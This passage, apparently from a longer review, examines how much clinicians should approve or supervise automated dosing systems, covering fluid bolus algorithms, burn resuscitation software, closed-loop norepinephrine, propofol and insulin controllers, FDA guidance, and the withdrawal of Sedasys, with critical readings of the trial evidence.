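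1. A catheter in an artery sent the patient's blood pressure signal to a monitor, which calculated the heart's output and the variation in the pulse.
2. A computer read these values and predicted how the heart would respond to fluid. The prediction came from records of more than 400 earlier patients, corrected for this patient's response to previous boluses.
3. If the predicted response was large enough, the computer proposed a bolus.
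4. The senior anesthesiologist in charge accepted or refused it.
5. The computer had the infusion pump deliver the accepted bolus.

Anesthesiologists could refuse a proposed dose for any of four reasons: invalid readings of how full the heart was, a poor pulse signal, no sign that the patient lacked fluid, or a faulty device. They could also give fluid that the algorithm had not proposed, and did so once in each of five patients.

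The article is inconsistent about the size of a bolus. Its abstract gives 250 ml over 10 minutes, but the methods set a maximum of 100 ml over six minutes, and the results report boluses of 100 ml. The larger figure seems to be the volume whose effect the algorithm predicted. Patients also received a steady 6 ml/kg per hour, or 414 ml per hour at the median weight of 69 kg. A 100 ml bolus equaled only about 15 minutes of this background infusion, so an anesthesiologist risked little by accepting or refusing any one proposal.

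The trial counted a patient as a success if the anesthesiologist accepted at least 95% of the proposals. It was to continue beyond the first 19 patients only if at least 17 were successes. Eleven were, and an independent committee stopped the trial. Overall, the anesthesiologists accepted 165 of 205 proposals (80%).

This target was much stricter than it looks. The median patient had nine proposals, and one refusal in nine lowers the acceptance rate to 89%. If anesthesiologists had accepted each proposal independently with a probability of 95%, the chance of accepting all nine would have been 0.95⁹, or 63%, and about 12 of 19 such patients would have been successes. An expected 17 successes would require an acceptance rate of about 99%. Gricourt and colleagues concede that the target was too ambitious. In a study described in the review of fluid protocols, compliance was only about 85% even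 with a second anesthesiologist who did nothing but apply the protocol.

### Who was right when they disagreed

Of the 40 refusals, 26 concerned signals that were invalid because the patient had developed an irregular heartbeat, the pulse signal was poor, or the surgery was disturbing the monitor. An irregular heartbeat makes the pulse vary for reasons unrelated to fluid, so the algorithm was using a number that the physician knew was meaningless. The other 14 refusals were clinical judgments based on measurements that the algorithm also had. Excluding the 26 invalid-signal cases, the anesthesiologists accepted 165 of 179 proposals, or 92%.

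Gricourt and colleagues conclude that the system can help an anesthesiologist but cannot replace one. The 80% figure does not support the second claim, because the trial treated the anesthesiologist's usual management as the "gold standard". All 14 clinical refusals therefore count against the algorithm, even if some of those boluses would have helped. An algorithm that predicted better than physicians would also disagree with them, and according to the article, physicians predict the response correctly only about half the time. The 165 acceptances have the same problem, since some of the accepted boluses may have done nothing.

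Measured responses would have been more informative. The monitor was already tracking cardiac output, so the researchers could have reported how often output rose after an accepted bolus. To measure responses for the 14 clinical refusals, they would have needed to give some of the refused boluses anyway, perhaps at random. That might have been ethically acceptable because each bolus was only 100 ml.

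Average cardiac output was adequate in 15 of the 19 patients, but only seven spent at least 85% of the operation with a pulse variation below 13%. Gricourt and colleagues suspect that inexperience with the system was the cause, because anesthesiologists refused 38% to 47% of proposals in three of the first five patients. They recommend a learning period of 5 to 10 patients.

The 26 refusals over invalid signals are the trial's best evidence for keeping a physician involved, but they do not show that the physician has to approve each bolus. Software could presumably detect many bad signals itself. Gricourt and colleagues seem to agree that approving each bolus is unnecessary, since they say the real task is to stop the system when its signals are invalid or the risk of fluid overload is too high.

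The commercial version of the algorithm returned the decision to clinicians. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) reports that Edwards Lifesciences bought the system in 2014 and sold it as advisory software called Acumen Assisted Fluid Management. The monitor prompts the clinician to consider a bolus, according to the trial protocol *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention*. Avital and colleagues note that studies of this product have compared the effects of recommended boluses with those of clinician-initiated boluses, a comparison the French trial did not include.

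### Hourly advice for severe burns

A severe burn makes blood vessels leak, and patients with burns over 20% or more of the body usually need a continuous infusion for the first day or two. Clinicians often start from the Parkland formula:

fluid in the first 24 hours (ml) = 4 × weight (kg) × burned area (% of body surface)

An 80 kg patient with burns over 40% of the body would receive 12,800 ml at 4 ml per kilogram for each percent of the body burned. Half of this goes in during the first eight hours, so the starting rate would be 800 ml per hour. Guidelines disagree about the multiplier, which ranges from 2 to 4 in *Comparative Analysis of Recent Burn Guidelines*, so a starting rate of 400 ml per hour would also be acceptable. Clinicians then adjust the rate every hour to keep an adult's urine output between 30 and 50 ml per hour, because the kidneys make less urine when they receive too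 little blood. Urine output is a rough guide, since it correlates only weakly with the delivery of oxygen and blood to the tissues (Romanowski and Palmieri, 2017, *Pediatric burn resuscitation*).

Giving too much fluid can kill. According to the Joint Trauma System's *Burn Care* (2025), a US military guideline, burn patients from Iraq were given far too much fluid in 2006, and some died of burns they could have survived. *Burn Resuscitation* (Endorf and Dries, 2011) cites a study that suggests one cause of the excess: clinicians were less likely to reduce the rate when urine output was high than to raise it when output was low. Nurses who overruled insulin proposals mostly leaned toward giving less, but with burns the bias is toward giving more, perhaps because shock is a more immediate threat than swelling.

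The US Army Institute of Surgical Research wrote a program to advise on the hourly rate and began using it in its burn unit in November 2007. Salinas, Chung and colleagues, in *Computerized decision support system improves fluid resuscitation following severe burns*, describe the calculation. They plotted fluid and urine for 39 earlier patients. The infusion rate fell exponentially with the hours since the burn (*h*), while urine output followed a straight line. Dividing one by the other gives the fluid a typical patient needs for each milliliter of urine:

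expected fluid per ml of urine = X·e^(−Y·h) ÷ (M·h + N)

X, Y, M and N are constants fitted to the 39 patients. The program then repeats this cycle every hour or half hour:

1. A clinician enters the fluid given and the urine produced.
2. The program draws a line through the last three urine readings above zero and projects the next one.
3. It compares the projection with a target of 40 ml per hour and calculates a change in the infusion rate, adjusted for the patient's weight, burn size and current rate.
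4. It reduces the change when urine output (*U*) is near the target, using the factor 1 − e^(−(U−40)²/25). At 45 ml per hour, 63% of the change remains, and at 42 ml per hour only 15%.
5. The clinician accepts the proposed rate, or chooses another and records a reason.
6. The clinician sets the rate on the pump by hand.

The projection in step 2 can make a sensible proposal look wrong. If the last three readings were 60, 50 and 40 ml, the program projects 30 and proposes more fluid, although the latest reading is exactly on target. A clinician who looks only at that reading might reject the proposal.

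The commercial version, Burn Navigator, received FDA clearance in April 2013 (Meador, 2014, *Burn Resuscitation Decision Support System (BRDSS)*). It runs on a tablet and warns the clinician when the proposed rate is far from the current one, with thresholds of 25% and 200 ml per hour. According to Allogy's *Acute Resuscitation*, its graphs also change color when the total fluid given passes 200 ml/kg and again at 250 ml/kg (16 and 20 liters for an 80 kg patient).

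Burn Navigator has no link to the pump. Meador identifies entering the urine output and setting the pump as the steps most prone to human error. Nurses also have to copy the same data into the hospital record. *Nursing Documentation Variability Among Burn Centers Using the Burn Navigator* (Coates, Rizzo and colleagues, 2022) compared the two sets of entries for 296 patients. Average weight, burn size and urine output agreed closely, but the time of injury was identical for only 26 patients. The differences were apparently under an hour, so they would usually have little effect on a formula that depends on hours since the burn.

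### Results in burn units

Salinas and colleagues compared 32 patients whose clinicians used the original program with 38 earlier patients:

| | Earlier patients (38) | With the program (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid before reaching the hospital | 5.0 liters | 3.2 liters |
| Fluid in the first 24 hours of intensive care | 15.0 liters | 9.7 liters |
| All fluid over 48 hours | 26.3 liters | 15.6 liters |
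| Time with urine output in range | 23% | 31% |
| Deaths | 44% | 29% |

The first row undermines much of the rest, because patients in the program group had received about a third less fluid before they reached the hospital, when no program was advising anyone. The earlier patients arrived between November 2004 and February 2007, a period that includes the military's worst trouble with excess fluid, and burn care was also changing independently of the program. The analysis left out 34 of the 66 patients treated with the program because they did not have 24 hours of recommendations. The groups were so small that the fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, although Salinas and colleagues call it significant.

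Clinicians often gave more fluid than the program proposed. Endorf and Dries describe a follow-up study in which clinicians followed its advice 83.2% of the time. They refused because they considered a proposed increase too large or too small, or because the patient's blood pressure was low. Urine output was in range more often when clinicians stayed within 100 ml per hour of the proposal. Salinas and colleagues credit the algorithm for this. But clinicians probably depart from the advice most often with the patients who are hardest to treat, and those patients would have had worse urine output at any infusion rate.

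The same problem affects a later study of Burn Navigator at five US burn centers. In *Initial Results of the American Burn Association (ABA) Observational Multi-Center Evaluation*, Rizzo, Liu and colleagues (2022) classed clinicians as having followed the device if the hourly rate was within 20 ml of its proposal at least 83% of the time. Burn shock, in which blood flow fails after a burn, was less common in patients whose clinicians had followed it. But a patient going into shock needs more fluid, so shock could have caused clinicians to depart from the advice. This is more plausible because patients with shock received more fluid than the Parkland formula recommends, according to a companion abstract by Rizzo, Coates and colleagues (2022), *Examination of Burn Resuscitation Complications from the Burn Navigator Observational Trial*.

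That abstract reports 156 complications in 92 of the 300 patients. Of these, 81 were shock or kidney injury, which the centers attributed to too little fluid. Another 62 were compartment syndromes, in which swelling cuts off the blood supply to muscles or organs, usually after too much fluid. Seventeen patients had complications of both kinds, which is a reason not to judge the algorithm's proposals against a single correct dose.

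The study had no control group, so it cannot show how many of these complications Burn Navigator prevented or caused. It was also not fully independent of the algorithm's developers. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Burn Navigator in Improving Resuscitation Outcomes* (Salinas, 2019) reports that two of the five centers had enrolled 184 of the first 252 patients. One of the two was the Army institute that developed the algorithm, and Salinas, who led the study, was one of the algorithm's inventors.

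In *Clinician satisfaction with computer decision support in the intensive care unit*, Mann, Allen and colleagues surveyed 82 burn unit staff about the unit's fluid program and glucose software and found them not yet convinced. Burn Navigator has nevertheless remained in use. Its manufacturer, Belmont Medical Technologies, says on its *Burn Navigator* page that it has been used for thousands of patients since 2013.

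### Newer software for burn fluids

The Arizona Burn Center in Phoenix built its own program, BIRDS, into the hospital record system in 2023. Richerbach, Islas and colleagues (2026) studied 66 consecutive patients in *Evaluation of a Novel Decision Support System (BIRDS)*. Clinicians followed 87% of the hourly proposals, although the abstract gives no threshold for how close a rate had to be to the proposal to count. Urine output was within the target range in only 20% of hours. It averaged about 0.9 ml/kg per hour, above the range's upper limit of 0.65, so patients were probably still getting more fluid than they needed.

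This was a large improvement on the center's earlier average of 2.3 ml/kg per hour, though a comparison with past patients cannot isolate the effect of BIRDS. The gap between 87% and 20% shows that clinicians can follow most of a program's advice and still miss the target most of the time. The advice may be poor, or the target may be too narrow for patients this sick, and it is impossible to tell which from an acceptance rate.

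Burn centers have also begun to test general-purpose language models. Tejiram, Hage and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing AI Decision Support Tools in Burn Resuscitation*, gave ChatGPT 5 the data that Burn Navigator had used for 18 patients and compared 387 hourly rates. The averages were almost the same, at 462 ml per hour for ChatGPT and 450 for Burn Navigator, but individual rates could differ widely. The abstract gives limits of agreement of −400 to 600 ml per hour, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences. It also reports a much narrower range, with about 95% of the differences within 200 ml per hour of the average difference. Even the narrower range allows differences of nearly half the average infusion rate.

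Tejiram and colleagues compared ChatGPT's rates with those of Burn Navigator, which they used as the reference standard, much as the French trial used the anesthesiologist. The comparison cannot show which rate was better for the patient when the two programs differed. The study also reviewed past cases, so no clinician had to accept or refuse ChatGPT's rates. A nurse who saw a proposal 200 ml per hour away from the current rate might well have questioned it.

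### Starting from the physician's own dose

In all these systems, the software proposes first and the clinician responds. Gupta, Lash and Nachimuthu (2020), in *Optimal Sepsis Patient Treatment using Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence*, reverse the order. The physician first chooses the amounts of several intravenous fluids for a patient with sepsis, and the algorithm then looks for nearby amounts with a lower predicted risk of death. It solves this problem:

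minimize *f*(patient, *x*), subject to |*x*₁ − *d*₁| + … + |*x*₅ − *d*₅| ≤ *b*

Here *f* is the predicted risk of death, *d* is the physician's amounts of five fluids, and *x* is the algorithm's amounts. Each amount is scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest in the data. The budget *b* limits the total change. With a budget of 0.3, the algorithm could raise one fluid by 0.2 and cut another by 0.1. A second model estimates how the new amounts would change the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results. Gupta and colleagues suggest smaller budgets for more experienced physicians.

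Choosing a dose first gives the physician something to compare the proposal with, and a small budget keeps the proposal close to that dose. The physician would still have to decide whether to accept the revised amounts, and Gupta and colleagues did not test that step.

The study used records of 1,122 hospital visits by patients with sepsis at a Boston hospital, with 10% kept for testing. With a budget of 1.0, the average predicted risk fell from 46% to 37%. The abstract's claim that the model "can reduce mortality by 22%" refers to the average relative fall in predicted risk. No patient received the proposed fluids. The same model chose the fluids and estimated their benefit, so an improvement was bound to appear.

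The predictions look doubtful. The model predicted an average risk of death of 46% before any change, but only 22% of the visits ended in death, and the share in the test group was similar. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the physician's amounts with small random ones. With small budgets, the predicted risk was clearly higher than when they started from the physician's dose, but with large budgets the results were close. The physician therefore has little influence over the proposal when the budget is large.

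Past records can show how well a model predicts who will die and where its proposals differ from what physicians did, but they are much weaker evidence that changing the fluid would have saved anyone. On average, the algorithm proposed more sugar-containing fluid and less saline and lactated Ringer's, the usual fluids for low blood pressure. Physicians give the most of those fluids to the sickest patients, so a model can easily learn to associate them with death even if they help.

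The problem is worse because Gupta and colleagues averaged each measurement and each fluid over the whole visit. The averages do not show whether a fluid was given before or after a fall in blood pressure, and a physician choosing the first dose would not yet have them. The model also leaves out antibiotics and vasopressors. If norepinephrine restored a patient's blood pressure, the model could count the recovery as an effect of whatever fluid was running at the time.

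## Setting a target and limits, then supervising a pump that adjusts itself

Having clinicians approve every dose change works for insulin and fluid partly because a delay of a few minutes seldom does much harm. The same delay can be dangerous with norepinephrine, so the drug is an obvious candidate for closed-loop control.

In controlled trials, self-adjusting pumps have kept blood pressure, depth of anesthesia and blood glucose closer to target than clinicians did by hand. Nobody has yet shown that patients recover better as a result.

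### A simple controller for blood pressure

These systems usually steer by mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, which a sensor connected to an artery measures continuously. A proportional-integral controller, one of the simplest designs, calculates the pump rate from the current distance to the target and from the accumulated distance so far:

rate = starting rate + P × error + I × sum of errors

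The error is the target minus the measured pressure. P and I are constants that engineers choose, and larger values make the pump react more strongly. Suppose the target is 85 mmHg, the patient is receiving norepinephrine at 10 ml/h, P is 0.2 and I is 0.1, and the software recalculates every minute:

| Minute | Pressure (mmHg) | Error | Sum of errors | New rate (ml/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 10 + 3.0 + 1.5 = 14.5 |
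| 2 | 75 | 10 | 25 | 10 + 2.0 + 2.5 = 14.5 |
| 3 | 81 | 4 | 29 | 10 + 0.8 + 2.9 = 13.7 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 | 29 | 10 + 0 + 2.9 = 12.9 |

By the fourth minute, the pressure is on target and the proportional part has dropped to zero. That part alone would return the pump to 10 ml/h, which was too low, but the sum of past errors keeps the rate at 12.9 ml/h.

With a maximum step of 2 ml/h, the first adjustment raises the rate to 12 ml/h instead of 14.5. The patient waits longer for the full dose, but a false reading does less harm. If the sensor briefly shows 40 mmHg, the formula gives 10 + 9 + 4.5 = 23.5 ml/h, more than double the starting rate. With the limit, the pump reaches only 12 ml/h before the next reading.

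A maximum rate matters most when the drug is not working. Suppose the patient is bleeding and the pressure stays at 65 mmHg however much norepinephrine the pump delivers. The calculated rate rises from 16 to 18 to 20 ml/h, and would keep rising without a maximum of 20 ml/h. A pump that stays at its maximum is good evidence that the patient needs something other than norepinephrine.

The maximum creates a problem that engineers call windup. While the pump is held at 20 ml/h, the sum of errors keeps growing, reaching 300 after 15 minutes. If a transfusion then brings the pressure to exactly 85, the formula gives 40 ml/h, so the pump stays at its maximum. Even if the pressure rose further to 105, the rate would not begin to fall for about eight minutes. Well-designed controllers avoid this by freezing the sum whenever the pump is at a limit.

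Choosing the constants is difficult because patients differ widely in their response to norepinephrine. If the values are too high for a patient, the pressure swings above and below the target. *Automatic Blood Pressure Control in an Animal Model* (2026) describes a controller with a third term, which accounts for how fast the error is changing. In eight runs on one pig, the controller used a drug that lowers blood pressure. The pressure settled within 5 mmHg of the target in 3.4 minutes on average and overshot by 3.5 mmHg. The researchers refined the constants between runs, so these results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in another pig.

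### What the clinician still decides

In intensive care, the physician would normally order the target and the limits. The nurse checks that the sensor works before starting the system, pauses it when a reading is unreliable, and goes back to manual titration if the pump fails or the patient changes in a way the software cannot handle.

Clinicians also remain responsible for finding out why the pressure is low. The controller in the example calculates the same rate whether the patient is bleeding, has an infection or has just received too much sedative. Each of these needs a different treatment, and norepinephrine can hide the problem for a while.

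### The FDA's guidance

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers on designing and testing these devices. It is not legally binding, and it gives no specific recommendations for controllers that use machine learning. The agency prefers to discuss those controllers with each manufacturer.

Much of the FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control concerns sensors. A monitor that is accurate enough for a nurse to read may not be accurate enough to control a pump. The FDA asks manufacturers to work out how the controller will respond to noise, missing data and delays. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that the FDA also added mentions of sensors that gradually drift out of calibration, at GE's request, and of sensor failure,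 at Medtronic's request, after both device makers commented on the draft.

Some errors cannot be detected from the signal. If staff raise a patient's bed by 20 cm and leave the pressure sensor where it was, the reading will be about 15 mmHg too high. The waveform still looks normal, so a check for noise misses the error, and the controller cuts the norepinephrine dose even though the patient's pressure has not changed. A nurse who had just moved the bed might well suspect that the sensor was at the wrong height.

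In the FDA's example of a fallback mode, a pump whose sensor comes loose notifies the user and continues at a preset rate. The safest rate depends on the drug. Stopping norepinephrine could be fatal within minutes, whereas stopping an opioid is usually safer than continuing it without a working sensor. The pump could instead hold its last rate, but the failing sensor may already have distorted that rate.

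The FDA recommends that when a clinician takes over from the pump, the screen show how much drug the patient has received, recent vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to resolve the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should have the clinician enter what they gave by hand, because its dose limits would otherwise be wrong. Manufacturers should also allow for the user's reaction time and, if safety depends on a nurse stepping in, provide test results showing that nurses do so in time.

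A controller that works well can also hide a patient's deterioration. If the norepinephrine rate rises from 10 to 19 ml/h over two hours to keep blood pressure at 85 mmHg, the patient is getting much worse, but the low-pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure never falls. A nurse titrating by hand would have noticed the repeated increases. The FDA therefore wants devices to display past and current doses and to warn when delivery approaches its limit.

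The guidance also covers loss of skill. A nurse who rarely titrates norepinephrine by hand will have to do it when the controller fails, possibly while the patient is unstable. The FDA suggests simulations in which trainees experience automation failures and their own misplaced trust, but does not specify how often to repeat them.

### Trials of closed-loop norepinephrine

Joseph Rinehart, Alexandre Joosten and their colleagues have run most of the trials. Rinehart also helped design the fluid algorithm that French anesthesiologists supervised bolus by bolus. The group's norepinephrine controller combines predictions with fixed rules and is more elaborate than the formula above. According to the *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018*, the controller kept 250 simulated patients within 5 mmHg of the target 99.5% of the time when their condition was stable and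 88.6% of the time when it varied.

*Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (Joosten, Chirnoaga and colleagues, 2021) then randomly assigned 30 patients having abdominal surgery to the controller or to manual adjustment. *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 53 patients to the controller or to norepinephrine titrated by nurses during their first two hours in intensive care after major surgery, mostly liver transplants. An older trial by Merouani and colleagues (2008), summarized in the review *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, used a different controller to wean 39 patients with septic shock off norepinephrine.

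| Trial | Measure | Closed loop | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joosten and colleagues | Time more than 10% below usual pressure | 1.6% | 15.4% |
| Joosten and colleagues | Time below 65 mmHg | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Coeckelenbergh and colleagues | Time at 80–90 mmHg | 80% | 42% |
| Coeckelenbergh and colleagues | Time below 80 mmHg | 1% | 26% |
| Merouani and colleagues | Time until norepinephrine stopped | 28.5 hours | 57.5 hours |

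The figures are medians. In a four-hour operation, 4.5% of the time means about 11 minutes with blood pressure below 65 mmHg, a common lower limit, and 0.2% means about half a minute.

These are large differences, but the comparison in the Coeckelenbergh trial was somewhat unfair to the nurses. The target of 80 to 90 mmHg was higher than they normally aimed for, and Coeckelenbergh and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses may have needed time to get used to it. For safety, an investigator stayed to make sure the closed-loop system worked properly, but an ordinary unit could not spare someone to do this. Three authors, including Rinehart and Joosten, had a financial interest in Sironis, the company that developed the controller.

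The septic shock result is hard to interpret because Merouani and colleagues defined the end of shock as the moment norepinephrine stopped, and in one group the controller determined that moment. Part of the difference between the groups may be that physicians are slow to reduce a drug that seems to be working. Getting patients off norepinephrine sooner would still be useful, but patients in the controller group did not leave intensive care any earlier.

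*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomized trials with 215 patients. In the five trials that measured blood pressure control, patients on closed-loop systems spent 34 percentage points more time in the target range (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and 18 points less time with low pressure. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the trials used different controllers and targets, and their results varied a lot.

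The review also rates some of this evidence too generously. It judges the Coeckelenbergh trial to be at low risk of bias on the grounds that clinicians did not know which group a patient was in. That was true during surgery, but the researchers revealed the group 15 minutes after the patient reached intensive care, before the study period began. Nurses could also tell the group from whether they were titrating the drug themselves.

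### Trials with propofol and insulin

Anesthesiologists can estimate the depth of anesthesia with the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. They usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, tested a Chinese system called CONCERT-CL on 180 surgical patients at three medical centers. All received propofol by target-controlled infusion, in which the pump uses a mathematical model to reach a chosen drug concentration. The anesthesiologist adjusted that concentration in one group, and the software adjusted it in the other.

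Patients in the closed-loop group spent 84% of the time at a BIS of 40 to 60, compared with 80% in the manual group. This gain was small, even though the software made about 32 adjustments an hour and the anesthesiologists about 7. The software also did better on the trial's main outcome, a score that divides the size and variability of the errors by the time in range, so that lower is better.

*Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a larger review, covering 17 trials and 1,898 patients, that reached a similar conclusion. Closed-loop systems increased the time within 10 units of the BIS target by 17.6% and reduced the time in overly deep anesthesia. Patients also had their breathing tubes removed sooner. This last result matters most because the software controls the BIS and researchers also use the BIS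 to judge the software. If muscle relaxants or electrical interference distort the BIS, a controller can score well while the patient is too deeply or too lightly anesthetized.

The evidence on insulin in intensive care is more limited. Leelarathna and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 24 critically ill adults in Cambridge, England, to a closed-loop system or the hospital's usual insulin protocol. The system read a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusted the infusion itself. Patients' glucose was between 6 and 8 mmol/L for a median of 54% of the time with the closed-loop system and 19% with the usual protocol.

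### Better control without better outcomes

Patients care about surviving without a heart attack or kidney failure, and time in range is at best an indirect measure of that. In the review by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues, the risk of major complications with closed-loop norepinephrine was 0.73 times the risk with manual titration. The confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to more than a tripling. No trial found a clear difference in how long patients stayed in intensive care. The review mentions that a larger 2026 analysis by Chiou and colleagues, covering eight trials and 640 patients, also found better pressure control. Many of those patients were women having cesarean sections, whose blood pressure falls for different reasons.

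The trials were far too small to detect a difference in deaths or organ damage, and most lasted only a few hours. There is also reason to doubt that tighter control would help much. *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management*, a 2025 summary from the American College of Cardiology, covers two large trials of blood pressure management around surgery. IMPROVE-multi, which enrolled 1,142 patients at 15 German centers, tested individual pressure targets, and PRETREAT adapted treatment to each patient's risk of low pressure. Neither approach improved outcomes.

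If choosing a better target makes no difference, holding the pressure more tightly to an ordinary target may not either. The two trials do not settle this question, because they tested strategies for managing pressure, not controllers. Clinicians who titrate by hand often miss their targets, so the pressures of the groups in such a trial may differ less than intended. Closed-loop control would allow a cleaner test, and Coeckelenbergh and colleagues suggest using it throughout a patient's surgery and recovery.

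### A dose range for a short period

Zhu, Qiu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimizing Real-Time Oxytocin Administration to Prevent Postpartum Hemorrhage*, propose an arrangement between confirm-before-change and closed-loop control. Oxytocin makes the uterus contract. Hospitals infuse it to speed up labor and also give it to prevent heavy bleeding after birth. The proposed system would work as follows:

1. The physician sets an acceptable dose range for a short period ahead, such as 0 to 8 milliunits per minute, and a threshold that divides it, such as 4.
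2. The algorithm monitors the labor and recommends the part of the range above or below the threshold.
3. The physician picks a dose within the recommended part.
4. When the period ends, the physician sets a new range.

The algorithm cannot recommend a dose outside the range the physician has just judged safe. But the physician still has to choose every dose, and Zhu and colleagues' rule calls for more frequent changes than hospitals currently make. This could defeat the system's stated purpose, which is to reduce bedside monitoring and manual dose changes.

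No patient has received oxytocin under this system. Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 1,000 women from five US hospitals and on simulated patients. They estimate that it would have reduced average blood loss from 321 ml to between 115 and 150 ml, depending on the threshold. They tried to minimize only blood loss. Too much oxytocin can cause contractions so frequent that the baby runs short of oxygen, and their calculation does not include that risk.

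The estimated reduction is also doubtful. For each woman, Zhu and colleagues calculated the ratio of how likely her dosing history would be under the new rule to how likely it was under current practice. They multiplied her blood loss by this ratio, or weight, then added up the results and divided by the number of women. Dividing by the sum of the weights would have been safer, because if the weights average well below 1, the estimate falls even if nobody bled less. If every woman had lost 321 ml and the average weight was 0.4, the estimate would be 128 ml. A rule that often changes the dose tends to produce small weights, because it makes histories with few changes improbable.

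A further problem is that the optimizer may have reached the edge of the range it could search. At thresholds of 0, 2 and 4, each of the rule's four published constants is about 0.80 higher than its estimated value for current practice, and at a threshold of 6, each is about 0.95 higher. Four separate constants are very unlikely to move by the same amount unless the optimizer reached that edge. If it did, the size of the range largely determined the results, including the conclusion that heavier women need more frequent dose changes.

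### Approval and the failure of Sedasys

Closed-loop norepinephrine still appears to be experimental in 2026. The controller in the Coeckelenbergh trial ran on an ordinary Windows 7 laptop. In *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann call the wider technology a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit. Some newer work is still in animals. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* reports a test in eight dogs. The system controls norepinephrine and fluid, and it starts vasopressin, a second vasopressor, when the norepinephrine rate passes a threshold.

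Regulators have approved closed-loop control outside anesthesia, notably in home insulin pumps that adjust themselves. In TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* (2026), the anesthesiologist Shahid Ali explains that US hospitals can now use machines that automatically adjust anesthetic gas to a target the clinician sets. But the FDA has not approved target-controlled infusion, which is common in other countries. CONCERT-CL builds on that method, so a similar product would probably be hard to bring to the US market.

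The FDA once approved a partly automated propofol system called Sedasys, from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon Endo-Surgery. It sedated healthy adults during colonoscopy and examinations of the stomach. A physician-led team set the propofol rate. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and it tested alertness by prompting the patient to squeeze a handset. In a more cautious design than full closed-loop control, the machine could reduce or stop the infusion by itself if the patient became too deeply sedated, but only the clinical team could increase it.

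In a randomized trial of 1,000 patients, published by Pambianco and colleagues in 2011, patients sedated with Sedasys had less severe drops in blood oxygen than those given the usual sedatives. An FDA advisory panel had voted 8 to 2 for approval in 2009, but the agency rejected the device in 2010. Anesthesiologists' organizations opposed the device, arguing that propofol can easily take a patient from light sedation into general anesthesia. Ethicon appealed, and the FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 on the condition that an anesthesia professional be immediately available.

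Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016, citing poor sales, while it was restructuring its device business. Sedasys was supposed to save money by making a dedicated anesthesiologist unnecessary for routine procedures, but the approval conditions required hospitals to keep one close by. It also provided only light to moderate sedation, while many US patients and physicians had become used to deeper sedation. Both limitations probably contributed to the poor sales, as did the opposition from anesthesiologists, though it is hard to know how much each mattered. Harm to patients was not the reason for the withdrawal, so the failure of Sedasys is evidence about the market for such devices more than about their safety.

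### Whether each change needs approval

Speed and workload are the main arguments for letting the pump adjust doses without approval. To approve every adjustment that CONCERT-CL made, an anesthesiologist would have had to respond about every two minutes for the whole operation. Few people could do that attentively, and inattentive approvals would delay changes without adding much safety. Automation may be even more useful where staff are scarce. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* considers automation before patients reach the hospital, when a medic may be busy with other tasks.

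Software is also more consistent. In the Coeckelenbergh trial, the middle half of the closed-loop patients spent 68% to 88% of the time in range, compared with 22% to 65% for patients whose nurses titrated by hand. Manual control therefore depended much more on the patient, the nurse or how busy the unit was.

The argument for keeping clinician approval is that clinicians can catch problems the software cannot detect. A closed-loop version of the French fluid system, for example, might have given the 26 boluses that anesthesiologists refused because of invalid signals. The norepinephrine trials offer limited reassurance. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues saw no controller failures, but they tested the system on 26 patients for two hours each, and a total of 52 hours could easily miss rare failures. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*,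 a recent review, calls for standardized records of failures and clinician interventions.

The value of clinician approval depends on how quickly the drug acts and whether its effect can be undone. A controller can detect and correct an excess of norepinephrine almost at once, but excess fluid can stay in the body for days. In one trial of 38 surgical patients, reviewed by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues, the software adjusted norepinephrine itself but only advised clinicians on fluid boluses, which seems a sensible division.

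Having a nurse approve a norepinephrine change from 12.9 to 13.4 ml/h would add almost nothing, but a physician should come to the bedside if the rate has doubled in an hour. A hospital could let the pump adjust freely up to a moderate rate, such as 15 ml/h, and require a nurse to confirm anything higher. The pump would have to stay at 15 ml/h until the nurse responded, so the sickest patients would again face a delay, but their rising doses are also the ones that most need an explanation. The trials described here did not test such a threshold.

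## Remote review of proposed insulin pump settings

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and many wear a pump that delivers it under the skin day and night. At home, no nurse confirms each dose. The patient decides when to take insulin for a meal, and a physician or other diabetes clinician occasionally adjusts the settings the pump uses to calculate the dose. Software can propose new settings for the clinician to review remotely, and one approval then affects the dose at every meal for weeks.

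### The settings and one meal dose

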